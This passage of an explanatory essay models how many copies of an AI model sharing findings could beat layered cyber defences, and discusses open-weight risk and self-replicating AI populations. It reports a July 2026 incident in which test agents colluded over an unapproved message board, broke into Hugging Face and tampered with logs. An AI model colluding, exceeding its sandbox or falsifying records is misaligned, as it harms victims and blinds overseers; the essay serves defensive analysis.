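Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar jump on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on tasks rated easy rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

### Copies that pool what they learn

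An attacker can run many copies of a model at once and let each one use the others' results. Bacteria similarly pass one another resistance genes, but a gene carries only a solution that already works. Copies of a model can also share their failures, so that none retries a method another has ruled out.

The calculations below extend Lohn's 15-layer example to copies that share with each other, and are not results from the paper. As before, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of beating a layer and the defender notices 5 percent of failures, so a copy working alone gets through all 15 layers about once in 22,400 campaigns. If 100 copies each run one campaign without sharing anything, the chance that at least one succeeds is less than half a percent.

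Now suppose the copies share every method that works, and the defender responds to each alert by shutting out one copy but repairs nothing. The group needs about 300 attempts on average, of which 285 fail. The defender notices about 14 of the failures and shuts out 14 copies, but the remaining copies can get past all 15 layers. Shutting out copies barely slows the group, because the others still have the methods those copies found.

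If the defender instead instantly and completely repairs every layer after each alert, sharing gives the copies no advantage. The first alert makes everything the group has learned useless, so the group has to beat all 15 layers without triggering an alert. Its chance of doing that in any one campaign is again about one in 22,400, however many copies contribute.

Real repairs take time, so the outcome depends on whether the copies can beat the remaining layers before the defender finishes the repairs. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and the copies have to beat the layers in order. One copy making 300 attempts would need about 12.5 days. Now suppose a group keeps 100 copies working at once, replacing any it loses. It has a 99.4 percent chance of beating each layer within an hour, so it would finish in about 15 hours.

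Working this fast makes the group easier to detect. When 100 copies work on the same layer, about 95 fail each hour, and by the end the defender has noticed about 70 failures instead of 14. The first alert almost certainly comes within the first hour, which leaves the defender about 14 hours to repair the layers before the group gets through.

If the copies have to beat the 15 layers in order, and each layer takes at least an hour, adding more copies doesn't shorten the attack much further. Even a million copies need at least 15 hours. But if they can test all the layers separately, 1,500 copies could put 100 on each layer at the same time and have a 91 percent chance of beating all 15 in the first hour. Whether layers can be tested separately therefore matters even more against a group than against a single attacker, because a larger group can then finish faster.

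The 15-hour figure comes from round numbers chosen for the example, but it is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy. A defender who takes several days to fix a known flaw would be too slow in either case. The NCSC now advises organizations to patch flaws within hours. An incomplete repair leaves even less time before the next attack, because the group can start with the methods that still work.

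Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before an attacker does. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to search for flaws in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including one in its cloud systems that let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders have an advantage here because they can examine every layer in private without setting off an alert, but they have to find the flaws that matter and fix them without breaking the system.

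### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability pooled their work without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

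Hugging Face had contained the attack when it disclosed it on July 16, but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report says its agents were already using shared software in May to communicate in unexpected ways, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

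The defender has to repair its layers before the attacker solves them, and it can't begin until someone recognizes an alert and acts on it. A company that can fix its layers in a day may still lose if it takes weeks to understand what its monitors recorded. The isolation between agents was also a layer, and once it failed, a discovery by one agent could help the others.

The repairs in Lohn's model also depend on accurate logs. In this incident, the agents tried to tamper with logs, and 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A defender whose records are wrong may repair the wrong layers, so records need to be stored where the agents can't change them.

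The incident shows that agents can pool their findings on a large scale, but not how much this helped them, because nobody ran the same number of agents without a message board. OpenAI also ran the models with reduced safeguards on tests of hacking, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Copies with the same weaknesses

Identical copies of an agent also have a disadvantage, because whatever stops one may stop them all. Lohn observes this about today's worms, which are programs that spread themselves.

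Suppose a decoy catches 80 percent of attackers. If 100 attackers react to it independently, about 20 will get past, and the chance that the decoy catches all 100 is about one in five billion. If the attackers are copies that always react the same way, the decoy has an 80 percent chance of catching all of them and a 20 percent chance of catching none. The average number that get past is 20 in both cases, but a defender who must stop every attacker is far better off against the copies.

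Shared weaknesses among attackers therefore help the defender, just as shared weaknesses among layers help the attacker. They also make large numbers of attackers less dangerous than they appear, because a million copies that all make the same attempt should count as one attempt in the product rule.

Copies of a model seem to behave more alike on some tasks than on others. On Zero Energy, each model either succeeded in every completed attempt or failed in every attempt, which fits Lohn's description of worms. But the same version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in some attempts and not in others. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same instructions can take different approaches. The uniform results on Zero Energy may only mean that the network was well within the abilities of one generation of models and well beyond those of the previous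 one.

An attacker who plans can make the copies differ by giving them different instructions and tools or by using several models. The copies can also warn one another, so if one works out how to recognize a decoy, it could teach the others in a short message. The AI attackers that Cordeiro and colleagues tested gained this ability from knowing the published signs. A countermeasure that works only while the copies can't recognize it may therefore stop all of them at first but soon become ineffective.

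A weakness that the copies can't fix by sharing information, such as dependence on a single supplier, would be more useful to defenders. If every copy runs on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor them, block accounts or withdraw the model. This protection disappears with an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the model's safeguards and run copies on unmonitored private systems, and the developer can't take the release back.

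In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models to match the hacking ability of the Astra models during 2027. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. At the lower price, 1,200 attempts would cost about $1,400.

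### Populations that sustain themselves

In all these cases, a person or company started the copies and supplied the computing power. An AI system that spread like an infection would itself have to find computers that could run it, move its files onto them, and keep running there until it had made further copies.

Whether such a population grows depends on how many new copies each copy sets up before defenders remove it. If the average is 1.1, 100 copies become about 11,700 after 50 generations. If it is 0.9, the expected number left after 50 generations is less than one. Defenders can therefore make a population die out by keeping the average below one, even if they don't stop every attempt at copying. A shrinking population can still do a great deal of harm before it dies out, and a growing one makes more attempts on every other defense.

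Identical copies would again make the average unstable. A new filter or a patch for one widespread flaw could cut it from 1.1 to nearly zero in a day, and a newly discovered flaw could raise it just as suddenly. Copies that shared their findings could respond to a patch much faster than bacteria respond to a drug, because they wouldn't have to wait for a useful mutation to arise and spread.

The network simulations measure only part of what such a system would need. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and counted an attempt as a success once the agent had taken control of the research area. The agent didn't have to find new computing power, copy itself or stay hidden afterward. In the Hugging Face incident, agents did reach outside systems, but they came from OpenAI's own tests, so their number is not evidence of how well they could have multiplied by themselves.
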